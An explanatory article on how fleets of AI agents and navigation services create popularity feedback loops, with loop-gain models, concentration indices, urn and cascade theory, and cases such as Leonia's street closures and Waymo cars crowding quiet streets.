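# Popularity feedback loops when fleets of AI agents route crowds from shared data

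## What a fleet learns from the crowds it directs

Map services, shopping sites and AI assistants recommend roads, restaurants and products, and many of them learn from what people do next. This creates a popularity feedback loop, in which recommendations shape visits and those visits shape the next recommendations. Most research on these loops covers songs, films and goods sold online. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) examines them in physical places, where a recommendation can crowd a room or a street. A fleet is a group of many agents, apps or vehicles that run on one company's models and data. That company, which also controls the ranking rules, is the fleet's operator.

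### One evening

On a given Friday, ten thousand people in one city might ask the same assistant where to eat. Each request comes with a place, a time, usually a preference, and whatever data the operator already has about the person. The assistant ranks the places within reach and offers a short list. Some people follow the list, and others go where they had already planned to go. By midnight the operator has a record of many of those visits from phone locations, bookings, payments or reviews. Later it retrains the recommender on recent behaviour, and the updated model produces the next Friday's lists.

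Weng and colleagues built these stages into a simulation of food trips in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using real residents' daily schedules from anonymised GPS data. For each trip, the recommender picks twenty venues within travel distance, and a resident who follows it goes to one of them, more often one with a high score. At the end of each simulated week, the researchers retrain the recommender on the previous four months of visits, including those its own suggestions produced. A venue that no simulated resident visited in those four months drops off the lists, and if every trip follows the lists, it cannot return.

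The weak point in this cycle is the visit log, which doesn't separate visits the assistant caused from visits diners would have made anyway. It also has no data on how much people would have liked places the assistant never listed. Suppose two noodle bars are equally good, and last month one had sixty visits and the other fifty. A model trained on visit counts ranks the busier one higher, more people go there, and next month's counts seem to confirm the ranking. Whether the lead of ten grows or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor that multiplies a small lead in each round. A fleet that misjudges the two bars affects everyone who asks it, whereas a single diner who makes the same mistake affects one dinner a week.

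Exposure is how often a business is shown to people or agents who could choose it. The adoption rate is the share of trips or purchases that follow the fleet's recommendation. Concentration is the extent to which traffic or custom gathers on a few roads or at a few businesses. Steering means changing where people go or buy by changing what they see or what their agent chooses. It doesn't require bad intent, since an engineer who reorders the list to make it load faster also steers people. An operator's performative power is the most it could shift people's behaviour this way, on average.

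### Three causes of the same crowd

By Saturday there is a queue outside one noodle bar. The diners' agents may all have ranked it highest from the start, the fleet may have learned to rank it highest from visits the fleet itself caused, or its noodles may be better.

In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) explain why agents might share a preference before any feedback. Large language models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading models have overlapping training text, similar designs and similar fine-tuning. Agents' demand may therefore vary less than human demand, which varies with income, taste and experience. The paper offers a framework and a review rather than a new experiment, but it cites early evidence that shopping agents concentrate on a few typical products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially.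 It also describes influences that make choices more varied: different models choose differently, more randomness in a model's output spreads its answers, and an agent that knows its user well may choose as that user would.

Errors from shared preferences matter more than independent mistakes because they do not cancel out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers agents that buy on people's behalf and sometimes choose wrongly. If the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. If the agents all favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices can stop reflecting what people want. For the noodle bars, this means that a crowd of agents may provide hardly more information than one agent.

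An operator cannot separate the three causes using visit counts alone, since each cause raises the count, but it can do so by intervening. It can stop retraining a copy of the recommender and see whether crowding still builds. It can restart from the same point but give the small early lead to a rival. It can also randomly assign some first-time diners to places, then compare how many come back on their own.

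| Cause of the crowd | Retraining stops | A rival gets the early lead | Diners go by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share a preference | Crowding stays | The same place wins | The favourite earns no more return visits than its rivals |
| Agents learn from visits they caused | Crowding stops building | The rival tends to win | The favourite earns no more return visits than its rivals |
| The place is better | Crowding stays | The same place wins | The favourite earns more return visits |

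Weng and colleagues ran the first of these tests in simulation. They compared each recommender that retrained weekly with an otherwise identical control trained only once, at the start. Retraining raised the inequality of visits across venues by 6% to 15% over the control, depending on the algorithm and the city, and this increase is the effect of feedback. The inequality in the control comes from how the algorithm first ranked venues and from what residents already liked.

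The size of a real crowd will usually reflect both quality and the feedback loop. A slightly better noodle bar gets an early lead because it is better, and the loop may then bring it far more customers than the difference in noodles could explain. A business that has lost out should therefore ask how much of the gap each cause accounts for, since the fleet may be responsible for part of it even if the leading business is good.

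### What capacity changes

Any number of people can play the same song without spoiling it for each other. Weng and colleagues list three ways in which restaurants differ from songs. People choose among nearby restaurants at hours that fit their day. A restaurant can serve only so many customers at a time. Visitors also share the room, so a recommendation to one person changes whom the others meet, including those who never consulted an assistant. Much of this also applies to roads, where every extra car slows the cars behind it.

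Limited capacity works against the loop. As a popular venue fills up, it gets worse, and some of the demand goes elsewhere. In the simulation, each venue's weekly capacity is one and a half times the number of visits residents actually made to it in the matching week. A venue that reaches capacity drops off the lists until the following week. This keeps one restaurant from drawing all the diners, but the overflow goes to the highest-ranked places that still have space rather than to the emptiest ones. A neighbourhood can end up with a dozen full restaurants instead of one, while the rest stay as quiet as before.

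How well the recommendations adjust to crowding also depends on what the operator records. A navigation service that measures speeds can detect a jam it helped to cause and route the next cars around it. A restaurant recommender that only counts visits treats a full restaurant as a success. It doesn't record long waits or people who leave without being seated, so the restaurant keeps its rank even though diners have a worse evening.

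Hadfield and Koh raise a related worry about matching markets, such as dating, where agents search on everyone's behalf. Each person spends little effort searching, but if all the agents pursue the same options, the congestion might cancel the gain. Hadfield and Koh leave this question open.

### Measuring concentration on five cafés

Suppose five cafés on one street serve 100 customers in an hour, split 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4. The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, which is 50% for the busiest café and 75% for the busiest two.

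The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

2,500 + 625 + 225 + 36 + 16 = 3,402

Five cafés with equal shares of business would score 2,000, and a single café with all the business would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the street's index gives about 2.9, so the street is roughly as concentrated as one with three equal cafés.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole list. One way to compute it is to take the difference in customers between every pair of cafés, add up the ten differences, and divide by the number of cafés times the number of customers:

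(2 + 11 + 21 + 46 + 9 + 19 + 44 + 10 + 35 + 25) / (5 × 100) = 222 / 500 = 0.444

Zero means perfect equality. With five cafés the maximum is 0.8, when one of them takes everything.

The choice of which cafés to include can reverse the result. Suppose the two smallest cafés lose their ten customers to the largest, so that the counts become 60, 25, 15, 0 and 0. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises to 4,450, and the Gini coefficient over all five cafés rises to 0.58. But an analyst who drops the two empty cafés gets a Gini of 0.30, and could report that customers have become more evenly spread. Fixing the list before measuring prevents this. Weng and colleagues compute the Gini over every venue that residents visited in the first four months, whether or not anyone still goes there.

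Neither index changes when cafés swap ranks. A street where fashion moves the crowd to a different café every month can score the same as a street where one café keeps its lead. Detecting a feedback loop therefore requires tracking which café leads as well as by how much.

### How much custom passes through AI systems in 2026

AI systems still mostly give consumers advice, which a person may ignore. In BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations*, 45% of a panel of 1,002 US adults had used AI tools to find a local business in the past year, up from 6% a year earlier. ChatGPT alone reached 31%. The main report on the same survey, Murphy's *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (2026), ranks AI tools third among sources of local recommendations, behind Google and Facebook. It also shows that the share of people using Google for reviews fell from 83% to 71%.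 A survey by the marketing firm SOCi, reported in Stacker's *Americans are using AI to find local businesses* (2026), puts US use at 52%, up from 9%.

British figures are lower. Gover (2026), in *Almost one in five consumers use AI*, reports that 19% of more than 5,000 consumers use AI tools to plan visits to pubs, bars and restaurants. The figure is 39% in London and 16% elsewhere in the UK. These surveys use different questions, and several of the firms behind them sell services to businesses that would worry about the results, so there is better evidence that use is rising than for how common it is.

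OpenAI says its fleet has 1.2 billion active users and handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), but it has not explained how it made the comparison. It has also begun to let businesses create profiles that appear in ChatGPT's results (Sterling, *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, 2026).

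Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI tools to US retail sites grew 91% in a year, and that those visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources. Adobe does not give the share of all traffic that came from AI tools. People who ask an assistant about a product may already be close to buying it, so the higher purchase rate does not show that the AI tools persuaded anyone.

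People check the advice they get from AI. BrightLocal found that 97% of those who use AI for local recommendations compare them with real reviews at least sometimes, and 42% always do. Near Media's *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* cites a finding that 18% of people are comfortable contacting a business straight from an AI answer. In Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report*, only 5% of users go directly from the answer to a purchase.

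The market for decisions that agents carry out themselves is much smaller. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same shopping days in 2025, so agent orders equal about one dollar in 2,000 of that earlier total. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) reports that orders an agent completed from finding the product to paying for it ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season on Forter's network of merchants. The multiple is that large mostly because there were so few such orders a year ago. Distrust may hold the number down for a while. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust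 it to handle transactions.

The scale of booking and navigation is harder to estimate because the recent news covers features, not volumes. Google's chatbot Ask Maps began ordering food and reserving hotels in August, according to *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food* (Bonifacic, 2026). In November it began finding appointments and phoning businesses to book them, according to *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026). Google's announcement, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026), adds road-trip planning and route tips. A human driver can ignore a suggested route, but in a self-driving car that follows the fleet's route, the suggestion determines where the car goes.

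None of these percentages is an adoption rate. BrightLocal's survey counts someone who asked ChatGPT for a plumber once last spring as a user, just like someone who asks about every dinner. The British survey found heavier use among people who eat out more than three times a week, so the share of meals that AI influences may be larger than the share of people who use it. But people who double-check a recommendation may decide not to follow it, which would lower the adoption rate. Weng and colleagues assume in their main simulation runs that every food trip follows the recommendation, but they also tested adoption rates from 25% to 75% in Boston. Finding the real rate for a city would require matching the lists people saw with the places they went, and usually only the operator has both.

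## How to tell whether a small lead will grow

Whether the busier noodle bar's lead of ten visits shrinks or grows depends on how strongly the fleet favours the leader and how many customers follow the fleet's recommendations. A model of two cafés, with invented numbers, illustrates how these two factors combine.

### Two cafés and one fleet

Cafés A and B are the only places on a street, and A had a share x of last week's customers. This week a fraction a of customers follow the fleet, so a is the adoption rate. The fleet sends each of them to A with probability

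f(x) = x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g)

The other customers ignore the fleet and choose A with probability q, which reflects how much people like A when they decide for themselves. A's share this week is therefore

next x = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·q

The exponent g sets how strongly the fleet favours the leader. With g = 1, the fleet recommends each café in proportion to last week's visits. With g = 2, it squares the odds, so a café with 60% of the visits (odds of 1.5 to 1) gets 69% of the recommendations (2.25 to 1). With a very large g, it recommends only the busiest café.

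Suppose the cafés are equally good (q = 0.5), so an even split repeats every week. If A rises one point above half, its share of the recommendations rises by about g points, because the slope of f at an even split is g. Only a fraction a of customers act on the recommendations, so A is about a·g points above half the following week. The product a·g is the loop gain, and a small lead grows only when it exceeds 1.

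| Week | A's share, a = 0.8 and g = 2 (loop gain 1.6) | A's share, a = 0.4 and g = 2 (loop gain 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 50.4% |
| 6 | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 50.2% |

In the first case the split settles near 89/11. By then the fleet sends 98% of its followers to A, so it has almost nobody left to move there. B keeps mainly the tenth of all customers who ignore the fleet and prefer B. In the second case the split returns to even.

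If the loop gain at an even split is above 1, a small lead will grow, but it can stop short of a near-monopoly. With g = 2 and an adoption rate of 0.55, the gain is 1.1 and the street settles at about 66/34. Finding where the lead stops growing requires the full equation.

Other feedback models have similar thresholds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from each other's beliefs. Its threshold applies to the number of agents minus one, multiplied by two measures of trust between people and AI. When this product was 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth, but when it was 1.1, the belief converged on something false in every simulation.

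### How the worse café can win

Now suppose B is the better café, so that only 40% of independent customers choose A (q = 0.4), and keep a = 0.8 and g = 2. From an even start, A's share falls to about 9%. But if A starts with 60%, perhaps because it opened a month earlier, its share climbs to about 86% and stays there. Most independent customers still choose B each week, but they are too few to outweigh the followers. A's share settles at the higher level whenever it starts above about 53.4%.

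The closest published model to this one is in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* by Fleder and Hosanagar (2009). Their system always recommends the product with the higher sales so far, which corresponds to a very large g. Customers accept the recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise follow their own taste. When 55% of customers prefer the white product and 75% of purchases follow the recommendation, white ends with either 89% or 14% of sales. When 70% prefer white and half of purchases follow the recommendation, white still ends with the smaller share about 27% of the time.

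With a recommender this blunt, Fleder and Hosanagar's condition for two possible winners implies that a café preferred by 40% of customers can keep the majority if more than one customer in six follows the fleet. A regulator who knows the adoption rate but not how the fleet ranks places therefore can't tell whether the less preferred café could win.

### Adding chance

In the two-café model, the same start always leads to the same end, but real weeks also vary by chance. If 100 customers each pick a café at random, A's share will typically be about five points above or below half, so luck can easily reverse a one-point lead.

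Urn models add this chance. In the Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. If each ball represents a past visit, each new customer chooses A with a probability equal to A's share of past visits. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a more general version, in which this probability can be any function of A's current share. A's share tends to rise when the probability is above the share and fall when it is below. In the Pólya urn the two are always equal, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. If each café starts with one visit, every final split is equally likely.

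The Pólya urn therefore produces unpredictable shares without favouring a dominant winner. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows that feedback weaker than proportional instead leads to a predictable split that does not depend on the start, while feedback stronger than proportional leads to monopoly. In the café model, independent customers prevent a complete monopoly. They act like the fixed salary in one of Franchini's examples, where two people gain wealth partly from that salary and partly from what they already own. If the salary is a large enough part of the total, the wealth gap closes even though returns favour the richer person.

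The slope test still works when chance is included. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) restates a theorem that the share in an urn with a smooth response settles at a point where the response's slope is at most 1. There is also some laboratory evidence. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) uses an urn of this kind to model a sequential voting experiment. The urn has one stable share below a critical parameter value and two above it.

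An urn counts every visit since opening day, whereas the café model counts only last week's. The urn's longer memory makes the feedback loop much slower but does not remove it. With a loop gain of 1.6, A goes from 51% to 60% in five weeks in the café model. Franchini's growth equation implies that in an urn with the same gain, total visits must grow nearly fifty-fold for a one-point lead to become a ten-point lead. A recommender that retrains on recent months, like the one in Weng and colleagues' simulation, falls between the two.

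### Increasing returns

Lock-in means that a lead has become large enough to survive small changes against it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows how it can arise among rational buyers. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the buyers prefer one and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. While the technologies have similar numbers of users, everyone buys their favourite. If chance puts one technology far enough ahead, its extra usefulness outweighs the other group's preference, and from then on everyone buys the leader.

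An observer who knows every buyer's preferences still can't predict the winner, and the losing technology might have turned out better if it had received equal development. A small subsidy to the loser doesn't change the outcome. Arthur also considers the opposite case, in which each technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Buyers then switch to whichever has fallen behind, and the market divides evenly. The published version, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in.

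This account only partly fits cafés. A technology may improve as more people use it, but the fleet's recommendations give café A more exposure without making its coffee better, and a crowd can make the visit worse. Lock-in on the worse café is therefore harder to justify. It is also easier to weaken, because customers who stop following the fleet have no reason to stay with A.

### Herds without a fleet

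People can also crowd into one restaurant without a recommender. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Before anyone arrives, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this choice, which cancels out their own hint, so they rely on the 51% chance and go to A too. They would have gone to A whatever their hint, so their choice gives the third person no new information. The third person therefore faces the same decision, as does everyone after them, and all 100 people end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant.

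*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, which begin when people rationally ignore their own information because of what others have done. In the paper's simplest model, two matching choices at the start are enough to start one, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. If each person's private information is right 70% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 25%. The crowd does only slightly better than one person acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time.

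A cascade is fragile, unlike Arthur's lock-in. Even if a thousand diners have followed the first two, everyone knows that the thousand add almost no evidence, so a poor hygiene report can turn the crowd around. People who trust their own judgement also help prevent wrong cascades. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) cites work showing that a few people who do not reason in the standard way can be enough. A cascade may lose this fragility when a fleet counts visits. If the fleet treats each of the thousand visits as separate evidence of quality, one bad report will hardly change the ranking.

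| Model | Where shares end up | Predictable from the start? | Effect of a small later push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cafés, loop gain below 1 | One split | Yes | Shares return to that split |
| Two cafés, loop gain above 1 | One large share and one small | Yes, if the starting share is known | Shares return to the same split (lock-in) |
| Pólya urn | Anywhere | No | Shares move slightly and nothing pulls them back |
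| Increasing returns | One option takes nearly all | No | None (lock-in) |
| Informational cascade | One option takes nearly all | No | New information can reverse the crowd |

Human herding can add to the fleet's effect. Suppose people who ignore the fleet still notice which café looks busy, so that each extra point in A's share raises their probability of choosing A by h points. The loop gain becomes a·g + (1 − a)·h. With a = 0.4 and g = 2, the fleet alone contributes 0.8, and A's lead would fade. If h is 0.5, human herding adds 0.3, which brings the gain to 1.1, and the lead grows.

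### Estimating the loop gain from logs

The simplest estimate needs only visit counts. If A's share rises from 52.6% one week to 54.1% the next, its distance above half has grown from 2.6 points to 4.1, so the loop gain is about 1.6. This takes many weeks of data, because random variation can hide changes this small. Franchini describes a similar method for urns that recovers the whole response function from how the share changes over time. It works only while the share is moving. If a street settled at 89/11 years ago, its data give only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to predict what would happen to a small lead.

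Visit counts give only the product a·g, but the separate values matter when deciding whether to change the ranking or reduce reliance on it. The operator can estimate g by comparing each café's odds of being recommended with its odds in the visit log. If visit odds of 1.5 to 1 go with recommendation odds of 2.25 to 1, g is 2. To estimate a, the operator needs an experiment. If raising A's share of recommendations from 50% to 60% for a random group of customers raises A's share of their visits by four percentage points, a is 0.4.

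The share of people who go where the fleet suggested overstates the adoption rate, because some of them would have gone there anyway. Suppose the true adoption rate is 0.4 and the fleet suggests each café half the time. Followers account for 40% of customers, and half of the other 60% go to the suggested café by coincidence, so 70% of logged visits match the suggestion. With g = 2, an analyst who took 0.7 as the adoption rate would calculate a loop gain of 1.4 instead of the true 0.8, and would predict lock-in on a street that is returning to an even split.

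This kind of overcounting can be large. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied the browsing of 2.1 million Amazon users. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the items recommended beside them stayed flat, because any extra clicks from those products to the recommended items were then probably caused by the recommendations. Across more than 4,000 products, they estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The 75% may not apply to fleets of AI agents, because the data come from 2013 and 2014 and a shopper browsing products isn't much like a diner asking an assistant for one restaurant.

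Differences in quality cause a different mistake. Suppose nobody follows the fleet's recommendations on either of two streets, so a is zero. On the first street, the cafés are equally good and A gets 50% of visits. On the second, A is better and gets 70%. A fleet with g = 2 recommends A 50% of the time on the first street and 84% on the second. An analyst comparing the streets sees that A's share of recommendations is 34 points higher on the second street and its share of visits is 20 points higher, and estimates a at 0.58. That gives a loop gain of about 1.2, but the true gain is zero. A's better quality brought it more visits, and the fleet recommended it more often because of those visits.

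The estimate of g can go wrong in the same way. If a fleet ranks cafés only by star ratings, and good cafés have both more stars and more visits, the fleet will appear from the log to reward visits. One of the urns Franchini reviews gives each option a quality coefficient, separate from the exponent on its share. An analyst can likewise distinguish quality from popularity by including ratings in the estimate, or by following one pair of cafés over time while their quality stays the same.

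More data from a single street may not settle the question. Franchini shows that a Pólya urn produces exactly the same pattern of visits as a process with no feedback, in which A has a fixed appeal set by chance at the start, so no statistical test on one such log can tell the two apart. Comparing several independent starts can distinguish them, which is why the Music Lab experiment ran parallel copies of the same song market.

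### What the two-café model leaves out

Adding more cafés can make the loop more dangerous than the simple threshold suggests. Suppose twenty equally good cafés each have 5% of the street's customers, with g = 2 and a = 0.45. The loop gain at an even split is still a·g, or 0.9, so very small leads die out. But if one café reaches 7% while the others stay equal, it keeps growing until it has about 44%. As it grows, squaring the shares gives it most of the recommendations, because each of its nineteen rivals is so small. A short list also makes the loop more dangerous, since a café that drops off it gets no recommendations.

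Limited capacity can keep a lead from growing. If A has room for only 70% of the street's customers, it can't reach 89%. Crowding can also discourage people before a café is full. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) covers cascades in which each extra person makes a choice less pleasant. Cascades can persist if this added unpleasantness has an upper limit, but if it keeps rising, people end up alternating between the options. A full café also distorts the estimates above. Its visits stop rising while its recommendations continue to increase, so the adoption rate appears lower than it is.

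Personal taste tends to push towards an even split. A fleet that knows its users' tastes will send tea drinkers to the café with better tea regardless of last week's totals, which lowers g. But if the fleet learns from groups of similar customers, each group can have its own loop. Half the groups might lock in on A and half on B. The street's totals would then be even, although each group would rarely be sent to one of the cafés.

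Simulations with many products show that personalised recommendations can still concentrate sales. Fleder and Hosanagar found that a recommender can introduce each person to new products while sending many people to the same ones. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports the same pattern as adoption rises for every recommender tested except NeuMF, a neural network that left overall variety at full adoption close to its level with no recommender. The gain in individual variety may not last. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), where the adoption rate stays fixed and the recommender keeps retraining, the variety in each person's purchases shrinks over time with every recommender and dataset.

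## Tracing how navigation services move traffic

In the café models, a café that is ahead of its rivals attracts more customers, whereas a road that draws more drivers becomes congested, which usually sends later drivers elsewhere. But a navigation service can crowd a road even if it doesn't use popularity to choose routes. The fastest route for each driver can be bad for drivers as a group, and a service that recommends the same route to thousands of people can send them all onto it at once.

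### The fastest route for each driver

In an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads run from a suburb to a city centre. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if all of them do. Since the narrow road is never slower, every self-interested driver takes it, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes. This is the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route alone.

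If a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is

60x · x + 60 · (1 − x) = 60 · (1 − x + x²)

which is lowest at x = 0.5. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. This split is the system optimum. Nobody has a longer trip than before, but the split won't last by itself, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

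A service that gives each user the fastest route leads drivers to the user equilibrium. According to *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018), trip planners work this way, and research on routing has found a large gap between what individuals choose and what is best for everyone. A service could narrow the gap in Pigou's example only by sending some of its users to the wide road.

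| Drivers on the wide road | Time on the narrow road | Average time for all drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 54 minutes | 54.6 minutes |
| 20% | 48 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Moving the first tenth of drivers saves 5.4 of the possible 15 minutes. Çolak, Lima and González, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, also find that central routing saves significant time even if it gives only moderate weight to the social good. However, the drivers who move still travel for 60 minutes while everyone else travels for 54, so if those who move all use one app, they have a good reason to try another.

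### Following last period's faster road

Old data can cause crowding even where the user equilibrium and the system optimum are the same. Suppose 1,000 cars choose between roads A and B in each period, and each road takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it. With 500 cars on each, every trip takes 20 minutes. In one period, 510 cars take A and 490 take B, so B is slightly faster. If everyone then follows a service that recommends last period's faster road, all 1,000 cars take B, where the trip takes 30 minutes, while A is empty and would take 10. In the next period they all take A, and they keep switching each period, so every trip takes 30 minutes instead of 20.

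If a fraction a of drivers follow the service and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 20 + 10a² minutes. At 30% adoption that is 20.9 minutes, barely longer than the 20 minutes with no followers. But the followers' trips take 23 minutes, because they all crowd onto the same road.

A service can avoid these swings by moving fewer cars. Suppose it moves k cars for every minute by which one road was slower. Each period then multiplies a road's lead in cars by the loop gain, 1 − k/25. With k = 15 the gain is 0.4, and the lead fades. With k = 40 it is −0.6, so the lead changes sides each period but still shrinks. With k = 60 it is −1.4, and a lead of 20 cars on A becomes a lead of 28 on B, then 39 on A. The swings between two roads grow when the gain is below −1, whereas a café street locks in when the gain is above 1.

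Outsiders can't easily check how strongly a real service reacts. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* looked at Google Maps' peak-hour routes and suggests that the service may have responded to congestion only after it had formed, but Google did not publish its algorithm. Google Maps now forecasts traffic from users' live data and governments' historical data, according to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026). A forecast can prevent swings if it includes the cars the service is about to send.

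### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and lies close to the George Washington Bridge into New York City. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that drivers had cut through it for decades, but officials said apps such as Waze had led outsiders to overrun its roads. The police chief said more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of three nearby motorway exits, KSL's *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets* reports. The mayor told The Press Group that traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day to 12,000 when the bridge jammed.

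In January 2018 the borough of Leonia closed 60 streets to non-residents every day from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m., according to Olohan's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*. People with business in the town could still enter. The mayor said the aim was to move traffic to the main roads, not to reduce it.

The apps had stopped suggesting the side streets by the day the ban began, ABC7 New York's *New Jersey town closes streets to non-residents during rush hour* reports, so the closures could redirect app users without fines. It is unclear whether police issued any. Police told ABC7 New York that they had started issuing $200 tickets and that congestion had eased, but the borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ban. Local businesses complained that they were losing customers.

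A commuter named Jacqueline Rosa sued, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case. In *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the trial judge, Bariso (2018), explains that he struck down the closures that August because they restricted turns off a state road, Grand Avenue, which required approval from the state's transportation commissioner that Leonia hadn't obtained. News 12 reports that he also told the borough to inform navigation apps that the streets were open. Leonia passed revised ordinances in September, but in October the judge ordered it to cover its signs and stop enforcement, according to The Press Group's *Englewood 'In Limbo' as Leonia Street Fight Continues*.

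The commissioner then rejected the revised ordinances on their wording alone, relying on a legal opinion from 1955. In 2020 an appeal court reversed the decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, because the commissioner should have considered the borough's evidence before deciding. The commissioner reviewed the evidence and rejected the ordinances again. In April 2022 the same court upheld that rejection in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, which ended the attempt.

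The 2022 ruling also casts doubt on the borough's account of its traffic. The state's counts indicated that the rush-hour patterns did not come from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through Leonia to the bridge. The borough had relied heavily on a report from 1998, before these apps existed. The court considered only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable, so it did not check the counts. The police figures don't separate app users from other drivers. After four years of dispute, there was still no reliable estimate of how many cars the apps had sent through Leonia.

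### Waymo cars on quiet streets

One change to the routing rules for self-driving taxis can move many cars at once. In November 2025, a resident of South Court, a quiet street in Palo Alto, California, counted about 50 passes by Waymo cars in roughly an hour, sometimes seven or eight in a line. The Mountain View Voice (2025) reports that the traffic continued all weekend and returned to normal on Monday, after the resident complained to the city.

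Waymo said that a temporary restriction on a nearby street had caused its cars to use South Court more often, and that it had since removed the restriction. It denied testing there. It also disputed the resident's belief that the cars were empty, saying that their tinted rear windows make passengers hard to see. Any empty cars, it said, were probably driving to a pickup or a parking place. City staff saw no convoy when they followed up.

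Residents of Battleview Drive in Atlanta described something similar in May 2026. One told WSB-TV that about 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. Neighbours said the cars were empty and circled the cul-de-sac without picking anyone up. When someone put a child-safety sign in the road, eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around. A WSB-TV crew that visited later in the morning saw only one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat. According to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026), Waymo said in a statement that it had worked with its fleet partner to address the routing, but did not give a cause.

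There is no evidence that popularity learning caused either case. Waymo says that one blocked street in Palo Alto sent many cars down the same alternative. In Atlanta, residents said the number of cars had grown over about two months, which a feedback loop, a growing fleet or a new parking place nearby could explain equally well. Telling these apart would require Waymo's routing records.

Operating rules can also change which roads a fleet uses across a whole region. In November 2026 Waymo's cars had to stay off the freeways after videos showed dangerous manoeuvres on Interstate 280, according to Gazetteer SF's *Alphabet has rescinded Waymos' freeway privileges* (2026). Trips that would have used a freeway had to take local streets or not happen.

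### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

A simulation can compare the same city with and without navigation services, which is very hard to do on real streets. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the morning peak in three Italian cities. They estimated trips from GPS records of private cars and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They then raised the adoption rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, choosing at random which cars followed the service, and ran the simulation ten times at each step.

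The other cars took imperfect versions of the fastest route. Before choosing a route, the simulator multiplied the expected travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 to imitate drivers who don't know every street or who have their own habits.

The researchers defined route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one car used. It rose by about 1% at most at low adoption. It fell once adoption passed a threshold of roughly 25% to 50%, and at full adoption it was up to 14% lower than with no navigation.

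| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of CO₂ on main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest CO₂ in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12% to 14% | 18% to 36% | 70% to 80% |
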